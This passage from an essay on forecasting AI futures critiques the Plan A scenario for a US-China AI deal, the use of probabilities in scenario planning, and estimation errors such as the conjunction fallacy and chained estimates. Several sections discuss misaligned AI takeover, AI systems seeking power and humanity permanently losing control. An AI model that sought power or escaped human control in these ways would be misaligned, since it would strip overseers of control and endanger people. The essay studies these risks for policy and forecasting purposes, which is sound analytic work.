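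If a deal fails after several years, the next race could be far faster than the one it prevented, because the world will have kept building data centers. The plan would therefore put new data centers where the rival can destroy them, with China building in Canada and the United States building in Mongolia. Kokotajlo also considers remote kill switches. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data center. Without that hardware, inspectors could still check by hand that the chips were switched off, but nobody could use the chips in the meantime.

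80,000 Hours reports that Plan A's authors see a 5–20% chance that the plan or something like it happens, and that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. The figures in Lifland's supplement are somewhat different. Its range for adoption is lower, at 3–15%, which may be for a narrower version of the plan. The risk estimates are harder to reconcile. By Hamamoto's account, the individual authors put the chance of misaligned takeover under Plan A at 19–30%. A takeover that left people alive might not count as a total catastrophe, which would explain the gap, but a reader can't tell without a definition. Either way, Plan A's authors think a large risk would remain even if the plan were adopted.

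It is also hard to tell which parts of the story are advice. Kokotajlo's rule is that everything is a prediction except the main recommendations. For example, the government in the scenario shares its AI wealth with every American and gives foreigners much less. The team expects a government to do this, but Kokotajlo would prefer equal shares in the long run. According to the blogger thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario, still found it difficult to separate goals from concessions to realism. The team published a supplement to explain the difference, but it would be simpler to label each step in the text as assumed, recommended or predicted.

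### The politics that Plan A assumes

Astral Codex Ten openly states the central assumption that America "makes only good choices", while every other country behaves naturally and may try to thwart it. The scenario therefore covers in detail whether China would accept the offer, but assumes that Washington would make it.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. His best point is that the American and Chinese governments might both sincerely fear AI and still find no deal that both would sign. China would want access to American research and time for its companies to catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that protected a decisive American lead as containment.

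Friedman also objects that the president can't do most of this alone. Private companies own the data centers, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China is good at directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. Inspectors can find out whether a country is breaking the agreement, but they can't give its next government a reason to keep it. Friedman cites the plan's own estimate that the deal has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within the ten years the plan needs it to last.

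The AI Futures Project's 28% risk estimate assumes that the United States adopts the project's plan, and the project states the low odds of adoption, 3–15%, separately. But how the United States adopts the plan also affects how well the plan works. A deal with broad support in Congress would probably outlast one that a president imposed after a narrow win. Both estimates should therefore account for politics.

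In about ten of the project's own games, players began by assuming that the United States and China wanted something like Plan A, and these games went much better on average. About two of them still went badly after a cruder version of the deal restricted computing power without opening up research. Safety research made little progress for several years, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Ten games played by people who know the scenario are weak evidence about probabilities, but they are good for finding choice points. Anyone adapting Plan A should mark the 2032 and 2036 presidential elections as choice points, since either could end the deal.

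The choice of which options to include in a scenario also matters. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government doesn't just take over the AI companies, which could be popular with voters who dislike them. Plan B merges the leading companies' work into one project under the president, but it also involves sabotaging China. Plan A leaves the companies private, so a president who wanted both a deal and nationalized AI wouldn't find that combination in the main plan.

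People who expect catastrophe by default often prefer a shutdown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, restrict dangerous research and keep today's safe uses. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a member of the AI Futures Project said that a shutdown "might even be better than Plan A". The team recommends Plan A mainly because it expects any deal to break down eventually and wants as much progress as possible on safety research before then. Kokotajlo says he might change his mind if he were convinced that deals could last for decades. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it could produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI down. In effect, he adds a later choice point, at which governments either act on that evidence or continue developing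 AI.

*AI Pathways* (2025), from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technology, describes two hopeful futures for 2035. In one, people build powerful AI as controllable tools. In the other, they follow "d/acc", an approach that favors defensive and decentralized technology. The institute says that neither is a prediction or an endorsement, and it sets out the conditions that would make each one possible. It also worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to turn key milestones into questions that outsiders could forecast. Describing two futures makes it easier to see that a good outcome could take more than one form. Plan A is more useful to a president who has to act, because it names the decisions, compares them with worse alternatives and states that the plan will probably not happen.

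### Forecasts that change what they predict

Officials may read a forecast and act on it, which can make it wrong. Sarma and colleagues list this among the limitations of current AI forecasting. In an extreme case, which Jedlička calls the social singularity, people react so strongly to an expected breakthrough that they prevent it.

Two papers from 1954 addressed whether a public forecast can be accurate when people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered forecasts such as a published price that producers then react to. In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, Herbert Simon considered polls that cause some voters to switch to the leader or to the candidate who is behind. All three researchers concluded that an accurate forecast exists as long as the reaction is continuous, meaning that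 a tiny change in the published figure never causes a sudden jump in the result. The forecaster has to find the figure that comes true once people have reacted to it.

The first forecaster's figures show how this works. The risk is still 1% with an agreement and 19% without one, but now the chance of an agreement is four times the published risk, because a frightening forecast makes governments more willing to sign. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the chance of an agreement is 40% and the actual risk is 11.8%, so the forecast is too low. Call the published risk *r*. For the forecast to be accurate, *r* must equal the risk that results from publishing it:

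*r* = 4*r* × 1% + (1 − 4*r*) × 19%

*r* = 19% − 0.72*r*

*r* = 19% ÷ 1.72 ≈ 11%

At that figure, the chance of an agreement is about 44%, which gives a risk of about 11%.

A forecaster who didn't know the formula could still find the accurate forecast by repeatedly replacing the published figure with the risk it leads to. Publishing 10% leads to 11.8%, publishing 11.8% leads to 10.5%, and the corrections keep shrinking. This method depends on a mild reaction to the forecast. If the chance of an agreement were eight times the published risk, capped at 100%, the accurate forecast would be about 7.8%, but a forecaster who started at 10% and kept correcting would end up swinging between 1% and 17.6%.

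There may also be no accurate figure to publish. Suppose governments sign an agreement only if the published risk is above 10%, and the agreement lowers the actual risk from 19% to 1%. Any published figure above 10% then leads to a risk of 1%, and any other figure leaves the risk at 19%, so every figure is wrong once it is public. In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert criticized Simon's argument on related grounds, since votes come in whole numbers and can't change continuously. A forecaster of AI risk can partly avoid the problem, because the *probability* of an agreement can vary smoothly even though governments either sign or don't.

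Some forecasts can influence the outcome they predict, so more than one forecast could prove accurate. If each of two governments races because it expects the other to, a published 90% chance of a race might be accurate, but so might a published 10%, because the forecast affects what each government expects. Predicting that a plan will fail can also make failure more likely. thezvi replies "Not with that attitude" to critics who say that America or China would never agree to Plan A.

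This tempts forecasters to publish whatever number would do the most good. In the example with a multiplier of four, publishing a 25% risk would guarantee an agreement and cut the actual risk to 1%. But the 25% would be false, and governments that noticed would probably react less to the next warning. Forecasters can avoid this dilemma by publishing the two conditional figures, 1% with an agreement and 19% without one. Both stay accurate whether or not governments sign, provided publication affects only the chance of an agreement and not how well it works.

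### Whether deciders can predict their own choices

Forecasters outside government can reasonably put a 50% chance on an agreement, but that may not be reasonable for the president who will decide whether to sign it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of a decision shouldn't assign probabilities to the options the decider is choosing among. Isaac Levi defended a similar view, which philosophers summarize as "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument for it relies on betting. If someone will pay up to $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, they presumably think the chance of rain is about 50%. But if the ticket is worth $100 if the president signs, a president with no strong preference about signing could buy it for $90, sign, and make a certain $10 profit. The price wouldn't measure how likely the president had thought signing was.

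Another argument is that such probabilities are useless for making the decision. To choose well, the president needs to know that the risk is 1% after signing and 19% after refusing. Knowing that refusal is likely doesn't make refusing any better. Levi also argued that someone who was certain of choosing rationally, and knew which option was best, would have to give the other options zero probability and could then no longer deliberate about them.

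Critics find these arguments too strong. Wlodek Rabinowicz concluded in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), defending such probabilities as rational. A person can have a belief even if bets are a bad way to measure it. Someone who has ordered coffee every morning for years can be 95% sure of ordering it again while still reading the menu. James Joyce, replying to Levi in 2002, held that people can have beliefs about their own acts that depend on what they decide. On that view, being sure that you won't do something doesn't make you unable to do it.

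The dispute affects what a forecaster should tell a decision-maker. If Levi and Spohn are right, a president deciding alone whether there will be an agreement can't have a single figure for the risk, because the 10% figure assumes a 50% chance that the president will choose an agreement. The president can say only that the risk is 1% or 19%, depending on that choice. If the critics are right, the president can also have the overall figure, but still shouldn't treat a low chance of signing as a reason not to sign. Either way, the briefing should use the conditional figures.

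The argument has limits because real agreements depend on more than one decision-maker. An American president can assign a probability to China's answer without any philosophical difficulty, and Chinese leaders can do the same for the American answer. The president can also forecast whether a successor elected in 2032 will keep the deal and, if that seems unlikely, make the deal harder to abandon.

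## Attaching probabilities to scenarios

Many experienced scenario planners would decline to supply the two figures in the president's briefing, a 1% risk with an agreement and a 19% risk without one. They think probabilities for long-run scenarios do more harm than good, and that officials should prepare for several futures without ranking them by likelihood. Forecasters reply that officials will rank the futures anyway, and do it badly.

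### The planners' case for leaving them out

Shell's planners gave managers a few scenarios without probabilities. They wanted managers to question their assumptions about the oil market, and a manager who hears that one scenario has a 60% chance is likely to plan for it and ignore the rest.

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, particularly ones that nobody has prepared for properly. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI. By those criteria, a government with no plan for AGI arriving within two years should write one, even if most of its advisers expect AGI much later.

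The fullest version of the argument comes from climate policy. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes *deep uncertainty*, in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely the inputs are, or how to value the results. All three apply to the long-run future of AI. Under deep uncertainty, experts' probabilities may describe the world poorly, and people who rely on them may prepare for too few possibilities. Officials also tend to believe the expert estimates that fit their existing views.

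Lempert and his co-authors would start with the available policies. Analysts use a computer to generate thousands of possible futures, find the ones in which a policy fails, and look for cheap ways to protect against those failures. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the bad futures would have to be for a different policy to be better.

Suppose a licensing system for advanced AI would halve the risk of catastrophe, but would make the future 2% less valuable if no catastrophe happened. Let catastrophe be worth 0 and a future without it 100, and call the risk without licensing *r*. Licensing is worthwhile if:

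98 × (1 − *r*/2) > 100 × (1 − *r*)

Licensing is the better choice whenever the risk, *r*, is above about 3.9%. An official who puts the risk at 10% and one who puts it at 60% should both vote for licensing, so they don't need to agree on the number. They would need to discuss it only if someone in the room put the risk below that threshold, for example at 1%.

Lempert and colleagues admit that their method also needs a lot of subjective judgment, since someone has to choose the models, the range of inputs and the policies to compare. They think the traditional approach, which estimates probabilities first, is probably better when there are few ways to hedge. This seriously limits their method's use for AI. A city can hedge by building a sea wall with foundations strong enough to raise it later, but it is harder to see how a government would hedge between building superintelligence and not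 building it.

### The forecasters' case for including them

If the writer leaves out the probabilities, readers will guess them from the tone, the order of the scenarios or the wording. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, meant a probability of about 65%. His colleagues had all approved the phrase, but when he asked them what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

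A fund manager can draw on a century of financial data and a career's experience to judge how likely interest rates are to rise by one percentage point. The finance professor Rebonato, in *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them*, points out that the same manager has no such feel for climate scenarios, and so can't tell a pressing danger from something as unlikely as a meteorite strike. Readers of AI scenarios are even less able to judge the odds, because the physics of warming is at least well understood.

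Planners who withhold probabilities still judge likelihood when they choose which scenarios to include, and readers can't check those judgments. Sarma and colleagues want scenarios to be "plausible", and climate researchers define a plausible scenario as one whose likelihood is not negligible. A large asteroid strike next year would be highly consequential, and no country is ready for one, but most governments leave it off their lists because it is so unlikely.

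### How climate scientists handled the same dispute

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It warned that the spread of the scenarios did not indicate how likely any of them was. In its next assessment, the IPCC used the scenarios to project warming of between 1.4°C and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100, again without assigning probabilities.

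The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001), arguing that people who want to combat global warming first have to assess how likely it is. Grubler and Nakicenovic, two researchers who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (*Nature*, July 2001). They wanted scientists to study the full range of possible futures instead of guessing at the most probable one.

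Both sides were partly right. The published range did not show that both of its ends were very unlikely. Attaching probabilities to the same uncertainties gave a 90% interval for warming of 1.7°C to 4.9°C without climate policies, which is more useful to someone designing a sea wall. But the probabilities for emissions depended on guesses about population, technology and politics, which better physics could not improve.

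People react to forecasts. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) considered such reactions largely impossible to predict and suggested combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. For example, scientists can estimate how much warming a given emissions path would cause without estimating whether governments will choose it.

The dispute never really ended. The IPCC (2007) set out both positions without endorsing either. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modeling and still give no probabilities. They explain that doing so would take subjective judgments that climate researchers don't widely share. But they do specify that emissions in the highest scenario should be "as high as plausible", and they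 expect the most extreme scenarios to be less likely than those in between. They also judge that SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario of the previous round, has become implausible because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and emissions have grown more slowly than it assumed.

That last decision shows what can go wrong when a scenario has no probability attached. Rebonato complains that climate scientists and economists had mostly used the most severe pathway available in their studies. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) report in *On the death of RCP8.5* that when Van Vuuren and colleagues dropped it, the US president announced that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The scenario had described what high emissions would do to the climate but had not predicted that they would happen. With a published probability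 of a few percent, it would have been harder to mistake for a prediction, and researchers might have relied on it less.

DMDU Society's *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020) blames delay and indecision on using a single scenario, and recommends early steps that make sense across many scenarios and leave room to change course. Attaching probabilities might not have helped people who were determined to consider only one scenario.

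*Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) reported that experts think some emissions paths are likelier than others. Rebonato tries to assign probabilities to the hardest part, how much governments will do, using the carbon tax as a measure of their effort. The tax can't exceed 100% of GDP, it is unlikely to go far beyond the 8–10% that the world spends on healthcare, and its average should match the price of European emissions permits. He then chooses the probability distribution that meets these conditions and assumes as little else as possible. Another of his methods starts from the taxes economists recommend and shifts them down, because politicians have mostly ignored the advice.

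The two methods give similar answers, with median warming of roughly 2.5–2.7°C by 2100 and about a 35–40% chance of more than 3°C. Both depend on today's carbon price, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Still, the exercise shows that forecasters can say something about political uncertainty without claiming to know much. Someone forecasting AI outcomes could set similar bounds, for example on how much computing power a government could hide from inspectors, but there is no market price that shows how much governments will sacrifice for safety.

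For AI, the best compromise is to attach probabilities to outcome categories but not to the individual stories, which explain how those outcomes could happen. The probabilities should be conditional on policy wherever a policy would change them. If the forecaster can only justify a range from 0.1% to 50%, a single figure in the middle would mislead readers. The forecast should instead give the range and the level of risk at which the decision changes.

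### Why a detailed story feels likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some of them estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future with both events includes a suspension. But the typical estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

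Tversky and Kahneman published this result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) and called the error the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion supplied a reason for suspending relations, which made the suspension easier to believe than one with no stated cause. The analysts' experience as professional forecasters gave them little protection against the error.

Scenario writers often give reasons for the events they describe, and these can make the events seem more likely. "AI causes a disaster that kills a million people by 2035" may sound like scaremongering. The same disaster sounds more plausible if the writer adds that a company cuts its safety team during a price war, a discontented employee leaks a model, and a cult uses the model to design a virus. Yet the longer version has to be less likely. It is worth writing because it shows where someone could have stopped the disaster,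 but readers shouldn't treat how plausible it feels as evidence of how likely it is.

Counting cases helps forecasters avoid rating a specific scenario as more likely than a broader one that includes it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. A forecaster can do the same by imagining 1,000 possible futures, counting those in which an AI disaster kills a million people, and then counting how many of those involve a disaster caused by a cult.

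### Why splitting an outcome makes it grow

Adding detail makes a single story seem more likely, and splitting a category into parts can also raise the total probability people give it. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people about a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group put the chance that the cause was natural at 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately and gave them 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%, even though these three together make up all natural causes.

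Naming a cause reminds people of it, which isn't always a mistake, since someone asked about "natural causes" may forget about strokes. People also tend to underestimate possibilities that aren't listed. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People thought about 8% of failures would have causes that weren't on it. When the researchers deleted several major causes from the diagram, the estimate for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. People given a scenario set with five vivid futures and an "other" category will probably assign too little probability to "other".

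The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the effect in political experts. In exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts considered scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada, dividing the possibilities into finer and finer branches. As they imagined each branch in detail, they found more of them believable, and their probabilities for a set of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The problem was worse among the experts Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one. Foxes were the better forecasters in his larger study, but the willingness to take each story seriously that helped them in ordinary forecasting made them more prone to this error.

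When splitting a scenario inflates its probability, rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 100% removes only part of the inflation. Suppose a forecaster starts with 20% for catastrophe, 30% for an intermediate future and 50% for flourishing. The forecaster then splits catastrophe into four kinds and, considering each separately, gives each 10%. The total is now 120%, and rescaling it to 100% leaves catastrophe with 33%, the intermediate future with 25% and flourishing with 42%. Catastrophe has gained 13 percentage points because it was the only category the forecaster split.

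A forecaster should therefore estimate each category both as a whole and as the sum of its parts, and find out why the two estimates differ. If the parts include a danger the forecaster had overlooked, the larger estimate may be better. Otherwise the forecaster should lower the probabilities of the parts. The seven categories for the year 2100 need this check too, especially if someone divides extinction by cause and leaves the other categories undivided.

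### Multiplying along a chain

A scenario that requires several events is only as likely as all of them happening together. If seven steps each have an 80% chance, the chain has a 21% chance (0.8⁷). At 90% per step, it has a 48% chance. People rarely notice how quickly the probability falls, because each step seems close to certain on its own.

The best-known chain of conditional probabilities in AI forecasting comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he broke one kind of AI catastrophe before 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

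| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---:|---:|
| Building AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the AIs in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
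| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is out of date. He made it more than a year before ChatGPT, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the steps. The 65% he gave the first step now looks the most dated. Sarma and colleagues record that forecasts of AGI's arrival have since moved from around the middle of the century toward the near term. Raising the 65% to 95% and changing nothing else would give an overall estimate of 7.5%.

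Readers can make such changes to the chain themselves, which they can't do with a bare p(doom). The chain also shows how sensitive the result is. Changing both of the 40% figures to 60% would more than double the answer, to about 12%, and few people could explain why 40% is right and 60% is wrong. A chain can show people where they disagree, but it won't resolve the disagreement. When ten reviewers put their own numbers into roughly the same structure, the philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002% and Soares at more than 77%.

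### What long chains leave out

Yudkowsky thinks arguments of this kind are systematically misleading, and calls the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His favorite example is an August 2015 article in which the election analyst Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver suggested a 50% chance at each stage, which gives about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

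People often make this error because they don't really imagine that the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than most people thought, so the chance of surviving the sixth should be well above 50%. Similarly, if safe AI systems turn out to be much harder to build, and deployed systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage while seeking power, then AI is probably difficult to control, so the next step should get a higher probability than it would have had at the outset.

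The size of the error can be large. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. If AI is hard to control, each of seven steps has a 95% chance. If it is easy to control, each has a 65% chance. The average for any single step is 80%, so a careless forecaster multiplies seven 80s and gets 21%. The correct figure is the average of the two chains:

0.5 × 0.95⁷ + 0.5 × 0.65⁷ ≈ 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 5% ≈ 37%

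Once six steps have happened, AI is almost certainly hard to control, and the seventh step has a 92% chance. A forecaster who multiplied the right conditional probabilities for every step would also get 37%, so the multiplication isn't at fault.

People are also reluctant to assign numbers like 98%, even to nearly certain steps, because doing so feels arrogant. Over enough steps, their lower estimates multiply into a very confident claim that the event won't happen. Splitting an obvious step into three can lower the result further, the opposite of what happens when someone splits a category and adds up the parts.

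A further objection is that the outcome could happen without the chain. Carlsmith's steps describe one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power for themselves. They leave out catastrophes caused by a dictator whose AI obeys every order. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 14%. If the chain's conditional probabilities are right, their product is the probability of that one route and a minimum probability for the whole outcome category.

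Soares argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that a good outcome requires many things to go right, such as solving the technical problem, having a careful organization in the lead, and having a world that lets it act carefully. On his view, any one failure is enough for ruin. The earlier calculation then applies to the good outcome instead of to disaster. If seven things must go right and each has an 80% chance, the good outcome has a 21% chance and disaster has a 79% chance.

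The result therefore depends heavily on which outcome the writer chooses to break into steps. Soares's version has the same weaknesses as the one he criticizes. Successes can be correlated, since a careful organization is more likely to solve the technical problem, and he may have missed some routes to a good outcome. Writing both chains is an easy precaution. A forecaster who gets 5% for catastrophe from one chain and 21% for a good outcome from the other should ask whether the remaining 74% is a reasonable probability for intermediate futures.

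### Averaging over estimates that disagree

Even a well-built chain needs a probability at each step, and informed people give very different ones. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which the health economist Alex Bates wrote for a 2022 essay contest, tries to account for this disagreement. Bates surveyed 42 people who followed the debate on AI risk, using steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, given that someone invents AGI. When Bates asked the same people for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Yudkowsky would expect these gaps, but they could also come from ambiguities in the questions, some of which Bates acknowledged.

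Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, and multiply the six answers. After 5,000 rounds, about half of the results were below 3%, and a kind of average gave the headline figure of 1.6%. Bates borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it in 2018 to explain why we see no aliens. If a coin flip decided whether there were ten billion alien civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none.

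The explanation works for aliens, but it doesn't make the *probability* of an AI catastrophe 1.6%. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the risk is 0.1% and that it is 20%. In 1,000 such worlds, 500 would have the low risk and produce about half a catastrophe between them, and 500 would have the high risk and produce 100. That is about 100 catastrophes in 1,000 worlds, or 10%, which is the ordinary average (the *arithmetic mean*). The *geometric mean*, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is 1.4%:

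√(0.1% × 20%) ≈ 1.4%

An insurer that used 1.4% to price cover against the catastrophe would charge too little to stay in business. Bates used a similar average, the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.6% in this example too.

In around 5% of Bates's rounds, the risk was 50% or more. Those rounds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it can't be 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all the rounds was about 10%.

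Even that 10% is probably too low as a summary of what the respondents believed, because the method combines different people's answers in the same chain. If one person gives 20% at each of six steps and another gives 90%, multiplying each person's answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. Drawing each step's answer at random from the two people gives an average of only 2.8%, because most of the chains contain several of the low answers. People who are pessimistic about one step do tend to be pessimistic about others. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead, the arithmetic mean rose from about 10% to about 17%.

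When several forecasters have looked at the same evidence and estimated the same event, the geometric mean of their odds is still a reasonable summary of the group's judgment, partly because it treats the difference between 1% and 0.01% as large. But when a forecaster has a spread of possible risk levels, the chance that the event happens is the arithmetic mean of those levels.

The difference can reverse a decision. The licensing system described earlier was worthwhile if the risk was above about 3.9%. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% should support it, because the arithmetic mean, about 10%, is above that threshold. They would reject it if they wrongly used the geometric mean, about 1.4%.

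Bates is right that the average hides something important, though. In this example, the true risk is either 0.1% or 20%, never 10%. Licensing does more harm than good at 0.1% and far more good than harm at 20%, so finding out which is true before deciding would be worth about one point on the 100-point scale, or half the loss from licensing itself. Bates's advice that funders spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low is sound, even though the 1.6% figure is wrong.

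| Question | Figure to use | If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% |
|---|---|---:|
| How likely is the catastrophe? | Arithmetic mean | 10% |
| What is the typical size of the estimates? | Geometric mean | 1.4% |
| How likely is it that the risk is below 3%? | Share of the probability below 3% | 50% |
| Is it worth finding out more before deciding? | The whole spread | 0.1% or 20% |

### A coherence checklist

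A forecast that fails one of these checks must be wrong somewhere, and the writer can usually find the mistake without any new information about AI. Passing them all doesn't show that a forecast is right, since one that gives utopia a 99% chance could pass too.

1. Add up the outcome categories. If they don't come to 100%, find out which ones grew when you split them before scaling anything.
2. Compare every story with its category. No single route to extinction can be more likely than extinction.
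3. Remove one detail at a time from each story. The probability should rise or stay the same.
4. Estimate the opposite on a different day. Someone who gives human survival 95% on Monday and extinction 15% on Thursday doesn't yet have a forecast.
5. Recalculate the overall figure from the conditional ones, weighting each by the chance of its condition. The result should match the overall figure you gave directly.
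6. Put the dates in order. The chance that AI has caused a catastrophe by 2100 can't be lower than the chance that it has done so by 2050.
7. For each step in a chain, write a sentence describing the world in which all the earlier steps have happened, and only then choose the number. Add the other routes to the same outcome, and try a chain for the opposite outcome.
8. Label every average. If the figure stands for a spread of possible risks, publish the spread beside it.

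## Judging a confident probability for an unprecedented event

A forecast that gives either extinction or utopia a 99% chance can pass every check on that list, because the checks only compare a forecaster's numbers with each other. To judge whether the numbers are accurate, a reader has to ask what evidence supports them, and nobody has yet seen what a superintelligence does. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore probabilities of AI catastrophe altogether.

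### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, make the most thorough case against relying on probabilities of AI extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgment, and that estimates of AI extinction risk lack all three.

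Forecasters have tried to base such probabilities on past cases, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people can build superintelligence and whether they would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. Some assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but this is much shakier than any assumption in the asteroid calculation and doesn't address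 loss of control.

The remaining reason to trust such a probability is the forecaster's record. Suppose someone with a superb record on elections announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it, because skill at forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of AI extinction, and they add that a record can't show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events.

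They object only to using these numbers in public policy. Their book *AI Snake Oil*, from the same year, is harsher and calls estimating such a probability "not meaningful" (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). The essay's position is easier to defend because it accepts probabilities for unique events in principle and rejects these ones for lack of support.

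### Declining to give a number

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Hickman works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and has a stake in the dispute, but the point is sound. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much.

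Narayanan and Kapoor even come close to giving a figure. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, they objected that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. By that standard, an optimist's p(doom) is at most about 0.015%.

Hickman's best example is the lead-up to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In late January 2022, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and on February 9 Al Jazeera ran a headline saying that Russia would not invade. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance at 34% in mid-December. They raised it to 45% by January 28 and to 70% on February 11, 13 days before the invasion. Those figures were far more informative than the headlines. But the answer came within 11 weeks, and forecasters had many earlier invasions to use for comparison.

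Numbers also make mistakes easier to catch, including one of Hickman's. Hickman imagines a skeptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, the skeptic would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction gives a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's total. Nobody could have caught the error if the skeptic had said only "very unlikely, though I'd worry more after a big attack".

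### Uncertainty supports neither side

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI, that extinction is a "distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that people should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander calls this reasoning a fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. If a 100-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, we would have no idea what was going to happen, and our uncertainty would be a poor reason to relax.

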